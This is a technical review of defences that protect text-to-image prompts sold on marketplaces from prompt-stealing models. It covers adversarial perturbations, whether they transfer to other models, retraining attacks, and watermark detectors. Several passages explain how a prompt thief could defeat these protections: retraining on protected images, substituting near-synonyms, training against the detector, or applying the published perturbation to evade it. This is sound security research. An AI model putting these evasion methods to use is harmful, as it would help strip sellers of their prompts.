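Here s is the original showcase, ŝ is the protected copy, B is the captioner's image encoder and C is CLIP's. Zhao and colleagues set α and β to 0.5, so the sum is 1 when the copy is identical to the original. Both similarities are then at their maximum and the gradient is zero, so in practice the defender has to start from a slightly altered copy.

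Unlike PromptShield, PromptGuard doesn't push the attacker towards true modifiers, because its loss has no target description. A marketplace could also apply PromptGuard without sorting each prompt into artists and other modifiers, but the defender can't choose what the attack gets wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested PromptGuard on the same 24 marketplace images used to test noise, the puzzle effect and the visible watermark. Higher scores mean a more successful attack, except for LPIPS, where lower scores do.

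| Measure | Unprotected | PromptGuard | Visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.5% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| SBERT similarity | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.901 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| LPIPS | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.735 |

The success rate of 27.8% corresponds to 20 of 72 attempts, compared with 45 without protection. It is close to CLIP Interrogator's 27.1% on unprotected images. Measured by CLIP image similarity, however, PromptGuard did barely better than the visible watermark, even though the defender knew which captioner and CLIP encoder the attacker would use.

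### A small shift across a threshold

The success rate fell by more than half, while the average SBERT similarity fell by only 0.025. Many scores were probably close to the success threshold of 0.8, since the average without protection was just below it.

Eight invented scores reproduce the result almost exactly. The second row subtracts 0.025 from every score in the first.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average | Above 0.8 |
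|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.799 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Protected | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.774 | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Prompts D, E and F go from success to failure, although their meaning has hardly changed. With a threshold of 0.75, the same shift would reduce successes only from six to five.

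The decline may have been uneven, with PromptGuard leaving most prompts unchanged and badly damaging a few. But even if all of it came from the 25 lost successes, those prompts would have lost only about 0.07 each on average. PH2P's unreadable strings scored about 0.61 in the same tests, so 0.774 is still much closer to Prometheus's normal score than to the score for gibberish.

A higher average score can come with a lower success rate. On unprotected images, Prometheus had an average SBERT score of 0.814 with FLUX as its proxy model and 0.799 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but its success rate was 58.3% with FLUX and 62.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

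For a seller, the average is therefore the better guide to how much wording PromptGuard hides. GPT-4o's descriptions of the unprotected images also averaged 0.774, so by this measure PromptGuard reduced a specialised attack to the level of a general model that anyone can use.

### BLIP's vector moved and CLIP's did not

Zhao and colleagues report that the combined loss fell from 1 to about 0.45, and that almost all of the decline came from BLIP. If CLIP's similarity stayed at 0.9, it contributed 0.45 to the loss under their weights, so the similarity between BLIP's vectors for the original and protected images was about 0.

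Prometheus still recovered much of the prompt, probably because it doesn't depend on BLIP alone. It also uses CLIP, the LPIPS network, and a fixed list of modifiers. PromptGuard barely changed the image's CLIP vector and did not target LPIPS.

In a separate test with FLUX as the proxy, removing the extra phrases that Prometheus takes from its 400 captions reduced SBERT similarity by just 0.018, from 0.814 to 0.796. PromptGuard reduced it by 0.025, only slightly more, although it should also have damaged the caption that Prometheus starts from.

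Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP's resistance to its training on billions of examples, compared with a much smaller set for BLIP. This is doubtful because Shen and colleagues made CLIP Interrogator choose absurd modifiers with a much smaller perturbation, and that tool uses CLIP to choose them. The combined loss may be the cause instead. BIM uses only the sign of the total gradient, so if BLIP's gradient is larger than CLIP's at most pixels, BLIP determines the direction of most changes. Setting α to 0 would show how far CLIP's vector moves when CLIP is the only target.

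### TokenGuard and the modifiers worth hiding

TokenGuard first chooses which modifiers to protect. Deng and colleagues look for ones that are both rare and influential, since hiding a modifier with no visible effect would be pointless. TokenGuard also includes a separate watermark for tracing stolen prompts.

After discarding the most frequent 10% as too easy to guess, they measure how much each remaining modifier contributes to the picture:

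C(m) = H(M) − H(M₋ₘ)

M is the picture generated from the full prompt, M₋ₘ is the picture generated without modifier m, and H is a quality score. Deng and colleagues use style similarity for H. Suppose the full prompt scores 0.95. If the score falls to 0.80 without "cut paper diorama", to 0.91 without "teal shadows" and to 0.94 without "elegant", the contributions are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each contribution by their sum gives weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Deng and colleagues found that fewer than 20 words or pieces of words accounted for over 90% of the total contribution.

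The 10% cut can't apply to the whole Lexica vocabulary. Lexica has 77,616 different modifiers, so the cut would remove the 7,762 most common. PromptStealer's classifier has labels for only the 7,672 most common, so it can't predict rarer modifiers whether or not the image is protected. None of its labels would remain after the cut, and the perturbation would have nothing to suppress. Deng and colleagues must have ranked a smaller set, perhaps the classifier's own labels.

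The white-box perturbation then minimises a weighted loss over the set T of protected modifiers:

L(x′) = Σₖ∈T cₖ · [ −log( 1 − fₖ(x′) ) ]

Here x′ is the protected image, fₖ is the classifier's score for modifier k, and cₖ is its weight. In this step, Deng and colleagues estimate the weights from text similarity instead of style similarity. Before weighting, a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 0.11. The classifier computes each score by mapping a raw number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to that raw number is cₖ · fₖ, so the perturbation concentrates on influential modifiers that the classifier would otherwise return.

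Unlike PromptShield's target, this loss includes only the protected modifiers, so it does not reward raising the scores of the other true modifiers.

### TokenGuard's results and an unclear baseline

Deng and colleagues compared the original and recovered text with CLIP text similarity, first for the modifiers and then for whole prompts:

| Condition | Protected modifiers | All modifiers | Whole prompts |
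|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer, condition not stated | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| White-box perturbation | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The perturbation almost eliminated the similarity between the protected modifiers and what the attacker recovered. It also made the full set of modifiers harder to recover, whereas PromptShield had made it easier. For whole prompts, similarity fell by only 0.04. Deng and colleagues attribute this small drop to modifiers overlapping in meaning, which lets an attacker recover some of a protected modifier's meaning from the others. The prompt's subject must also have kept the score up, because the perturbation did not target it.

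The baseline of 0.16 was already very low. In the same study, a plain BLIP caption scored 0.18 against whole prompts. PromptStealer therefore recovered little of the wording meant to be protected even from unperturbed images, as one would expect for rare modifiers.

It is also unclear whether the baseline row describes unprotected images. In the main comparison, PromptStealer had a text similarity of 0.69 on unprotected Lexica images. The baseline figure is 0.62, the same as its score under TokenGuard's black-box perturbation, which doesn't use the attacker's model. But Deng and colleagues list the black-box version separately, also at 0.62, so the baseline row is probably not a copy of it under another name. The two comparisons more likely used different samples of images, because the white-box figure also differs between them (0.58 in one and 0.61 in the other).

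The loss in whole-prompt similarity is therefore modest. It is 0.04 if both rows of the table use the same images, 0.08 according to the main comparison, and at most 0.11 if the highest baseline is compared with the lowest protected score.

The main comparison also shows what happened to the pictures:

| Measure | Unprotected | White-box TokenGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | 0.75 | 0.72 |
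| Style similarity | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Text similarity | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Prompt significance | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Prompt significance fell by about a quarter, but image similarity hardly changed. Much of the wording that PromptStealer recovers has little effect on the image, so an attacker can lose some of it and still generate a similar one. Deng and colleagues also ran other attacks on the protected images. Those attacks don't use the classifier that the loss requires, so only the PromptStealer results clearly represent a defender with full knowledge.

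### What full knowledge is worth

The raw scores of the three studies are not comparable. As with the visible watermark, the defences can be roughly compared by the share of an attack's lead over a plain BLIP caption that each one removed.

| Test | Lead removed, image similarity | Lead removed, text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, I-FGSM, against PromptStealer | 60% | 16% |
| PromptShield, C&W, against PromptStealer | 40% | 24% |
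| PromptShield against CLIP Interrogator | 217% | 58% |
| PromptGuard against Prometheus | 54% | 28% |
| TokenGuard against PromptStealer | 25% | 16% |

The figures for PromptStealer and CLIP Interrogator use CLIP text similarity, and those for Prometheus use SBERT. PromptGuard's image figure may be too high because Zhao and colleagues probably compared the recovered images with the protected copy instead of the clean original.

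The perturbations made only one attack, CLIP Interrogator, worse than a plain caption, and its user could recover the caption by deleting the added modifiers. In the other tests, the attacks kept between 40% and 75% of their advantage over a plain caption in image similarity and at least 72% of it in wording. A defender who fully knows the attacker's model can therefore hide a few chosen modifiers almost completely, but not most of the prompt.

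This could still help a seller whose prompt depends on one artist or one unusual phrase. PromptShield's human ratings are the best evidence for this benefit, although they cover only ten images. A seller whose prompt combines many ordinary modifiers would gain much less. The benefit also depends on the attacker using the expected model. PromptGuard's benefit disappeared when Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker a larger version of BLIP.

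## Tests in which the attacker switches models or retrains

An attacker can respond to a protected showcase by switching to another model or retraining one on protected images. In tests of these two responses, PromptShield, PromptGuard and TokenGuard lost nearly all their effect by most measures.

### PromptShield and PromptGuard on another model

Shen and colleagues computed PromptShield's perturbation on CLIP Interrogator and then ran PromptStealer on the protected images. They give no scores and say only that the results were "not promising". If this was the same perturbation as in their main test of CLIP Interrogator, its mean squared error was 0.0002, less than a third of the 0.0007 they needed to mislead PromptStealer directly. The perturbation also targeted CLIP's comparison of images with phrases, while PromptStealer uses a classifier that learned its own labels from Lexica images.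 They do not report the reverse test, in which the perturbation is computed on PromptStealer and the attacker uses CLIP Interrogator.

Zhao and colleagues tested PromptGuard by computing the perturbation on a version of BLIP with a smaller image encoder (ViT-base) and having the attacker switch to a version with a larger one (ViT-large). Lower LPIPS scores mean a closer match.

| Measure | Unprotected | Protected, same BLIP | Protected, larger BLIP |
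|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.5% | 27.8% | 67.9% |
| SBERT similarity | 0.799 | 0.774 | 0.804 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.901 | 0.824 | 0.915 |
| LPIPS | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.597 |

The attack did slightly better on protected images than on clean ones. The safest reading is that the protection disappeared, not that the perturbation helped the attack. The larger BLIP may write better captions, but Zhao and colleagues did not run it on the clean images to check. The difference may also be chance, since it is only 5.4 percentage points, little more than one of the 24 images, and changing the proxy model had moved the success rate by 8.3 points. The figure of 67.9% also matches no whole number of successes in 72 attempts.

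The attacker replaced only BLIP and kept the CLIP encoder that PromptGuard had also targeted. Since the attack lost no performance, the part of the perturbation aimed at CLIP must have contributed very little. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' observation that CLIP's vector hardly changed, which is why they chose to replace BLIP. The test is therefore highly informative about transfer between two versions of BLIP, but not about transfer between versions of CLIP.

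Prometheus takes about two minutes per prompt, so an attacker could quickly run it with several free captioners. The attacker wouldn't need to know which captioner the seller's perturbation was designed to fool, because a caption that didn't match the picture would be easy to spot.

### TokenGuard's black-box perturbation

PromptShield and PromptGuard both need a model to attack. Deng and colleagues designed a second version of TokenGuard for sellers who don't know the attacker's model, and it uses none of the attacker's networks. It first generates a picture that lacks the protected modifiers, then alters the showcase image so that a general-purpose image encoder represents it more like that picture.

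A diffusion model generates the target picture. Its prompt either says what to leave out or uses only modifiers outside the protected set. At each denoising step, the method also pushes the picture away from individual modifiers:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, q) + w · Σᵢ γᵢ · [ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) − p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, mᵢ) ], with γᵢ = 1 − Cᵢ / C_max

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, q is the prompt, mᵢ is a modifier and w sets the overall strength. The bracketed term is the difference between the model's prediction without any prompt and its prediction for that modifier alone. Cᵢ is the modifier's estimated contribution to the image, and C_max is the largest of these contributions.

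The weights are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the defence. Suppose three protected modifiers, "cut paper diorama", "teal shadows" and "elegant", have contributions of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Their values of γ are then 0, 0.73 and 0.93, so the method would push hardest against "elegant" and not at all against "cut paper diorama", the one most worth hiding. Deng and colleagues say they want to preserve the influential modifiers at this step, which would make sense if the sum covered only modifiers that the target picture should keep. But then the prompt alone would have to remove the protected ones.

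The second stage changes the showcase x into a protected copy x′ by minimising:

L(x′) = ‖ E(x′) − E(x_target) ‖² + λ · Σₗ ‖ φₗ(x′) − φₗ(x) ‖²

E is the encoder of a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses a picture into a small grid of codes from which it can rebuild the picture. The first term moves the copy's codes closer to those of the target picture. The second term keeps the copy looking like the original by comparing the responses φₗ of several layers of another network. λ balances the two terms. Deng and colleagues took the idea from Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles from imitation.

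The defence relies on the attacker's model reacting to the altered codes in much the same way as the VQ-VAE. That is doubtful, because a VQ-VAE is trained to rebuild pictures, and nothing in that training requires it to organise its codes by the qualities that modifiers name. The showcase also probably can't get very close to its target with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value, because the target is a newly generated picture whose objects may be in different places.

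The results for the protected modifiers support this. The black-box perturbation reduced PromptStealer's text similarity for those modifiers only from 0.16 to 0.13, while the white-box version had reduced it to 0.01. The score for all modifiers rose from 0.46 to 0.48, and the score for whole prompts stayed at 0.62.

### Nine attacks on the same protected images

Deng and colleagues also ran nine attacks on images with each version of the perturbation. The white-box version targets PromptStealer's classifier, so the other eight attacks also test whether its protection transfers. DI-FT, which the earlier comparisons left out, trains a captioner to write prompts and rewards it for matching the original prompt word for word.

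| Attack | Image similarity: clean | Black-box | White-box | Text similarity: clean | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| PromptStealer | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DI-FT | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
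| PEZ | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| PH2P | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Textual inversion | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| PromptThief | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The black-box perturbation lowered PromptThief's image similarity from 0.89 to 0.85, the largest drop for any attack. PromptThief still did far better on protected images than the other eight attacks did on clean ones. Its style similarity fell only from 0.63 to 0.61 under either version of the perturbation.

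The black-box perturbation lowered image similarity by about 0.01 on average. The white-box perturbation, which targeted PromptStealer, lowered it by an average of just under 0.02 for the other eight attacks and by 0.03 for PromptStealer, no more than for textual inversion or PromptThief. The advantage of knowing the attacker's model is clearer in the wording, where similarity fell by 0.08 for PromptStealer and by no more than 0.04 for any other attack.

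PromptStealer's text similarity fell by 0.07 under the black-box version. This looks like an exception, but the drop may not be real because PromptStealer's baseline is in doubt.

The smaller losses also cannot be attributed to the design of the perturbation, because Deng and colleagues did not test random noise within the same limit. The limit of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 brightness levels, and random noise of that size might also lower an attack's score by a point or two. At least one of their reported numbers also seems to be wrong. GPT-4o's prompt significance rises from 0.21 to 0.29 under the white-box perturbation, even though the two scores it combines, image similarity and text similarity, both fall.

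### A perturbation of CLIP against PROVE

Mallick and colleagues tested PROVE on images that they had perturbed to mislead CLIP. They ran the iterative fast gradient sign method for 100 steps with a limit of 8/255, moving CLIP's vector for the altered image as far as possible from its vector for the original. These are the DINO similarities between the target and the recovered picture:

| Images and generator | Clean | CLIP perturbation | Random noise |
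|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, FLUX.1 | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.632 |
| MS-COCO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.603 |
| Flickr30K, FLUX.1 | 0.610 | 0.604 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30K, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.593 | 0.578 | 0.574 |
| Lexica, FLUX.1 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| Lexica, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.608 |

The perturbation never lowered the score by more than 0.021, and random noise lowered it more in five of the six tests. The noise level is not stated, so the noise may have been much stronger than the perturbation. The wording of the recovered prompts also changed little. On Lexica images, SBERT similarity fell from 0.470 to 0.454 with FLUX.1 and from 0.493 to 0.480 with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

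Mallick and colleagues attribute the result to PROVE using CLIP only to check claims. If the perturbation misleads CLIP, the recovered prompt becomes vaguer but still describes the right picture.

This explanation depends on PROVE's vision-language model and object detector being independent of CLIP, but the detector is not entirely independent. *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023) introduced the detector, OWLv2, and describes building it on pretrained image encoders from CLIP and SigLIP. But the detector and the checking step use encoders of different sizes, so a perturbation would still have to transfer between them. Mallick and colleagues do not describe the image encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that supplies most of the wording. If that encoder was trained separately from CLIP, the explanation is plausible. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL with LLaVA, whose encoder comes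 from CLIP, would be a good test, because the perturbation might then affect the proposals as well as the checks.

It is also unclear how much the perturbation disrupted the checking step. The study identifies PROVE's encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14 but doesn't name the version of CLIP that the perturbation targeted. Even if the versions were the same, PROVE checks most claims on small regions that it cuts out of the image at full resolution. CLIP resizes these regions by different factors than it does the whole image, which would distort a pattern computed for the whole image. Most true claims may therefore have passed as usual. Comparing the number of claims that PROVE dropped for clean and perturbed images would settle this.

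Mallick and colleagues expect the same perturbation to do much more harm to attacks that rely on CLIP throughout, but they tested only PROVE on the perturbed images. Shen and colleagues' test of CLIP Interrogator gives this view some support, since the attack's image similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.51 under a smaller perturbation.

### Why a perturbation loses its effect on another model

Each change in a perturbation follows the sign of one model's gradient. On a second model, it helps the defender only where that model's gradient has the same sign. Elsewhere it works against the defender. If all the second model's gradients have the same magnitude g and its loss stays linear, the total effect is:

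ΔL = ε · g · n · (2a − 1)

Here n is the number of pixel values and a is the share of them at which the two gradients have the same sign. With 786,432 values, a gradient magnitude of 0.001 and an ε of 0.03, the formula gives these results:

| Share of values with the same sign | Rise in the second model's loss |
|---|---|
| 100% (the same model) | 23.6 |
| 60% | 4.7 |
| 52% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 |

Two captioners can agree that a picture shows a koala even though their gradients agree hardly more often than chance. Both use large features that people also see, such as the ears and the fur, but the perturbation is too small to alter those. It relies on faint patterns that matter to one particular set of weights. None of the studies measured how often the gradients of two attack models agree, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

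The table also suggests that transfer may sometimes work, because even modest alignment between models' gradients would produce a noticeable effect. A defender could look for changes that align with the gradients of several models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that future defences should break the link between a showcase and its caption whichever captioner the attacker uses.

### Retraining PromptStealer

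An attacker can also keep the same kind of model and retrain it to recover prompts from protected images. Shen and colleagues retrained PromptStealer's modifier classifier on images with PromptShield's perturbation, using the true modifiers as labels.

| Measure | Unprotected | Protected | Protected, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Modifier overlap | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
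| Image similarity | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 4.05 |

Text similarity rose above its level on clean images. The human rating recovered 85% of its loss, while image similarity recovered only about a fifth.

Several things could explain why the human ratings disagree with CLIP image similarity. Two people rated ten targets, which may not be typical of the test set. CLIP image similarity also predicts the ratings poorly in this study. In five other tests, attacks with an image similarity between 0.72 and 0.75 received ratings from 2.50 to 4.00. The recovered subject may also have been less accurate, because the attacker retrained only the modifier classifier and the subject generator still had to process a perturbed image. A less accurate subject would lower CLIP image similarity, which responds strongly to objects, but the raters should have noticed it too.

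Text similarity agrees with the raters. Retraining therefore probably restored most of the attack, with some doubt about how closely the new pictures matched.

The fall in modifier overlap from 0.74 to 0.49 is a small loss for the attacker. The retrained classifier probably responds less to PromptShield's push towards the other true modifiers. An attacker who kept both classifiers could take the ordinary modifiers from the original classifier and use the retrained one to look for missing artists. Shen and colleagues did not try this combination, which might recover more of the prompt than an attack on the unprotected image.

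Retraining can work because the perturbation depends on the modifiers it is meant to hide, so a pattern that keeps one classifier from detecting "greg rutkowski" may help another detect it. The perturbation also leaves the image's visible style intact. A classifier trained on enough protected images with their true labels can learn from both the pattern and the style.

An attacker can retrain on protected images without any seller's prompts, by taking images and their prompts from public collections and protecting the images with the published method. Deng and colleagues planned to keep their defence code public and share their attack code only with verified researchers, but an attacker would use the defence code to make these training images. They estimate that training PromptStealer from scratch costs about $95, the price of 24 average prompts. The attacker would also have to pay for computing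 the perturbations.

### Retraining PromptThief

Deng and colleagues repeated both stages of PromptThief's training on images protected by TokenGuard. In the final test, the retrained attack received protected images without their clean versions.

| Measure | Clean images | Protected images | Protected images, attack retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Style similarity | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
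| Text similarity | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Prompt significance | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The retrained attack did about as well on protected images as the original had on clean ones. But the perturbation had lowered PromptThief's image similarity by only 0.03, so retraining had little loss to reverse. The scores before retraining are identical to those for the white-box version of TokenGuard, which targets PromptStealer's classifier. If the test used that version, none of its perturbations were designed for PromptThief.

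PromptShield's result is the stronger evidence that retraining works, because its perturbation had badly damaged the attack it was computed for. The PromptThief test shows that an attacker can reverse a small loss in performance by retraining. A perturbation computed on PromptThief's own vision-language model might cause a larger loss, which retraining might not reverse as easily.

Neither study tested what happens if the seller then computes a new perturbation on the retrained model. Even if that worked, it would protect only future listings. An attacker who had saved the earlier images could still use the retrained model on them.

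### Near-synonyms of hidden modifiers

TokenGuard also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the attacker's model. Its white-box version lowers the scores of particular labels, but other labels can mean much the same thing. If a perturbation hides "cut paper diorama", a classifier may still return "papercraft" or "layered paper". Deng and colleagues argue that attackers can largely bypass the defence by using these alternatives.

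PromptThief's training encourages this. Its reward measures both similarity in meaning and word overlap, so "layered paper" would earn partial credit for each even without the exact phrase. The model also writes free text, so a defender has no fixed list of labels to suppress.

The scores for protected modifiers partly support the argument. PromptStealer's score of 0.01 under the white-box perturbation suggests that neither the phrases nor anything close to them survived. However, Deng and colleagues also scored the entire prompt, and that score fell only from 0.48 to 0.40 with the white-box perturbation and to 0.44 with the black-box one. Much of the meaning apparently remained elsewhere in the prompt. They didn't count near-synonyms or give examples, and some of the remaining similarity could come from the prompt's subject.

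A defender could try to suppress whole groups of related phrases, which may be easier for artists' names than for other modifiers. Shen and colleagues plotted CLIP's text vectors for the most common modifiers and found that artists' names formed a tight group, while modifiers for medium, movement and general quality were mixed together. A hidden artist's closest substitutes are therefore likely to be other artists, whom a defender can list. Substitutes for a phrase about texture or light are harder to list and could come from several categories.

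Suppressing the extra labels would be harder because the same limited changes to the pixels would have to hide all of them. Hiding every phrase that describes a visible style would also mean causing the model to misidentify something that is plain in the image.

### Tests that the studies leave out

None of the five main studies tried to remove the computed perturbations from the images before running an attack. This omission matters because blurring, JPEG compression and resizing require no training or knowledge of the defence, and they might weaken a perturbation even for the model it targets. Deng and colleagues tested their watermark against cropping, compression and changes of brightness and contrast, but they report no prompt-recovery scores for protected images altered in these ways.

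For a defender, the most useful missing test is of a perturbation computed on many models at once. The defender would minimise the average loss over, say, five captioners and five versions of CLIP, then test the result on a model outside that set. PromptGuard combines two networks, but BLIP's vector accounted for nearly all the change. With a larger set, the defender would need some way to stop the most vulnerable network from dominating in the same way. The defender might also need a larger perturbation budget, since a change that works against ten models is rarely the best one for any of them.

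The five studies also didn't test computed perturbations on current commercial vision-language models. The only commercial model they tested this way was GPT-4o, from 2024, and its image similarity changed by at most 0.01. Newer models may be harder or easier to mislead. Sellers can't compute gradients on a closed model, so any protection against it would have to transfer from an open one.

The tests also leave out some strong attacks. Li and colleagues did not test PromptMiner against a computed perturbation, and the study of PromptEvolver includes no test of protection. An attacker could also run several models on the same image and keep the details that appear in most of their outputs. A perturbation would then have to mislead most of those models in the same way, which is much harder than misleading one.

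## Watermarks that trace stolen prompts, and larger random seeds

Some defences use methods other than misleading the model that reads the showcase. Deng and colleagues combine TokenGuard's perturbations with a watermark intended to reveal that someone has used a stolen prompt. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, propose making an image's random seed harder to recover, because an attacker can use the seed to test candidate prompts. There is little other work on such defences. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of risks in diffusion models, even calls prompt copyright protection unexplored, although Shen and colleagues had already tested PromptShield.

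### What the watermark detects

An invisible watermark is usually a faint signal that someone adds to a picture. Deng and colleagues describe theirs in similar terms, but their method adds nothing to the picture. It trains a detector to recognise the visual features of the protected modifiers, the rare and influential phrases that TokenGuard selects. A fixed image encoder turns a picture into a vector z, and a one-layer network turns the vector into a confidence between 0 and 1:

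W(z) = σ( w · z + b )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b. The positive training examples are pictures with at least one protected modifier. The negative examples are pictures with none and pictures that carry a protective perturbation. The detector reports a watermark when the confidence is above 0.5.

If a seller protects "cut paper diorama", the detector learns to recognize cut-paper dioramas from the encoder's vectors. Any picture with that look should trigger it, whether its maker stole the prompt, bought it or came up with the same phrase. Protecting only rare modifiers makes accidental matches less common, but a match on any one of them is enough to trigger the detector.

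Deng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee that limits false positives. They calculate the upper limit from the error rate on test images but don't give its value. The guarantee doesn't cover people who use the modifier independently, because a picture that contains it counts as a correct detection whoever wrote the prompt.

Even ordinary false positives could be a serious problem for a seller searching a large website. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures come from a stolen prompt, and the detector is right 95% of the time both for those pictures and for the rest. It would find 95 of the 100 but also flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A seller could use these alarms to decide which pictures to examine, but not as evidence of theft.

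A dishonest seller could also exploit the overlap by protecting a phrase that other people already use. *SWAP* (2025), a study of watermarks for soft prompts in CLIP models, describes a similar false claim attack, in which a developer registers a watermark that also appears in other people's independently developed prompts and then claims to own those prompts.

A watermark with a specific message would be better evidence of where a picture came from. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes an image service whose prompts include special words that specify the message. A complete prompt produces a high-quality picture carrying the message, an incomplete one produces a blurred preview, and an invalid one produces a black image. The scheme is meant to link pictures to the service's users and control what those users receive. An attacker who recovered only the descriptive part of the prompt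 could still run it on a different generator.

### Accuracy after edits and retraining

Deng and colleagues tested the detector with PromptStealer and PromptThief. The table gives its bit accuracy, for which guessing would score about 0.5.

| Attack and condition | No edit | Cropping | Brightness | Contrast | JPEG | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
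| PromptThief | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| PromptThief, weak avoidance training | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| PromptThief, strong avoidance training | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| PromptStealer, white-box perturbation | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PromptStealer, black-box perturbation | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PromptThief, black-box perturbation | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

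JPEG compression and brightness or contrast changes had almost no effect. Cropping lowered accuracy by 0.09 for PromptStealer and 0.12 for PromptThief, probably because it can remove some of the features. The combined edits lowered accuracy less than cropping alone, so they probably left out cropping or cropped less.

PromptStealer's score of 0.95 is surprisingly high. The attack recovers the protected modifiers poorly, so pictures made from its prompts should often lack the features the detector relies on. Deng and colleagues say they integrated the watermark into the two attacks, which could mean they built a detector on each attack's image encoder instead of testing pictures made from each attack's prompts. If so, the 0.95 shows that the detector recognises modifiers, but not that it can trace prompts stolen with PromptStealer.

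The adaptive test clearly does involve pictures made from stolen prompts. Deng and colleagues retrained PromptThief with a penalty for prompts whose pictures triggered the detector:

reward = r − λ · penalty

Here r is PromptThief's usual reward for matching the original prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the detector's accuracy on unedited pictures fell from 0.89 to 0.71. With λ at 0.3, it was 0.61 on unedited pictures and between 0.60 and 0.66 across all the edits. If the 0.61 weights stolen and unmarked pictures equally, and the detector still classified 89% of the unmarked ones correctly, it caught only about a third of the stolen ones.

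These results contradict Deng and colleagues' claim that the watermark remains reliable under adaptive attack. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that it withstands common edits by someone who isn't trying to avoid it.

The adaptive test doesn't include scores for the recovered prompts or their pictures, so it is unclear how much avoiding detection degrades them. The attack may have avoided detection by dropping the protected modifiers, which would partly achieve what the seller wanted, or by finding other wording that kept the style. The training also takes more computation than PromptThief's usual reinforcement learning, because the penalty requires generating a picture for each candidate prompt. The attacker also needs the detector or a good substitute, which could be trained with the published defence code.

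### Why the watermark and the perturbation conflict

Adding TokenGuard's perturbation lowered bit accuracy from 0.95 to 0.39 for PromptStealer and from 0.89 to 0.57 for PromptThief. The two defences conflict because the perturbation hides the features of protected modifiers from a model, while the watermark relies on a model detecting them. Deng and colleagues conclude that the perturbation obscures the watermark without preventing the theft.

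The detector's training probably makes the conflict worse. Its negative examples include perturbed pictures, so it learns to classify perturbed pictures as unwatermarked. That could explain an accuracy below 0.5. It would also explain why the white-box and black-box perturbations lowered PromptStealer's score equally, although only the white-box version had hidden the protected modifiers effectively. Training the detector on perturbed pictures as positive examples might reduce the conflict, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

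This explanation assumes that the test pictures carried the perturbation. If they did, a thief could use the seller's defence to avoid detection by applying the black-box perturbation to pictures generated from the stolen prompt before publishing them. The thief wouldn't need access to the detector to do this. JPEG compression would not help the seller much, since it raised accuracy on perturbed pictures by at most 0.02.

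### The robustness theorem

Deng and colleagues also give a theorem about how far a picture's vector must move before the detector misses it. They put the minimum distance at 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For a one-layer detector, the actual distance from z to the decision boundary is:

d = |w · z + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose ‖w‖ is 1 and the detector gives a stolen picture a confidence of 0.70. Then w · z + b is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, so the boundary is 0.85 away. Moving the vector by 0.90 directly against w lowers the confidence to 0.49, and the detector misses the picture. The theorem gives a minimum distance of 2, more than twice the actual distance. The actual distance is less than 2/‖w‖ whenever the confidence is below about 0.88.

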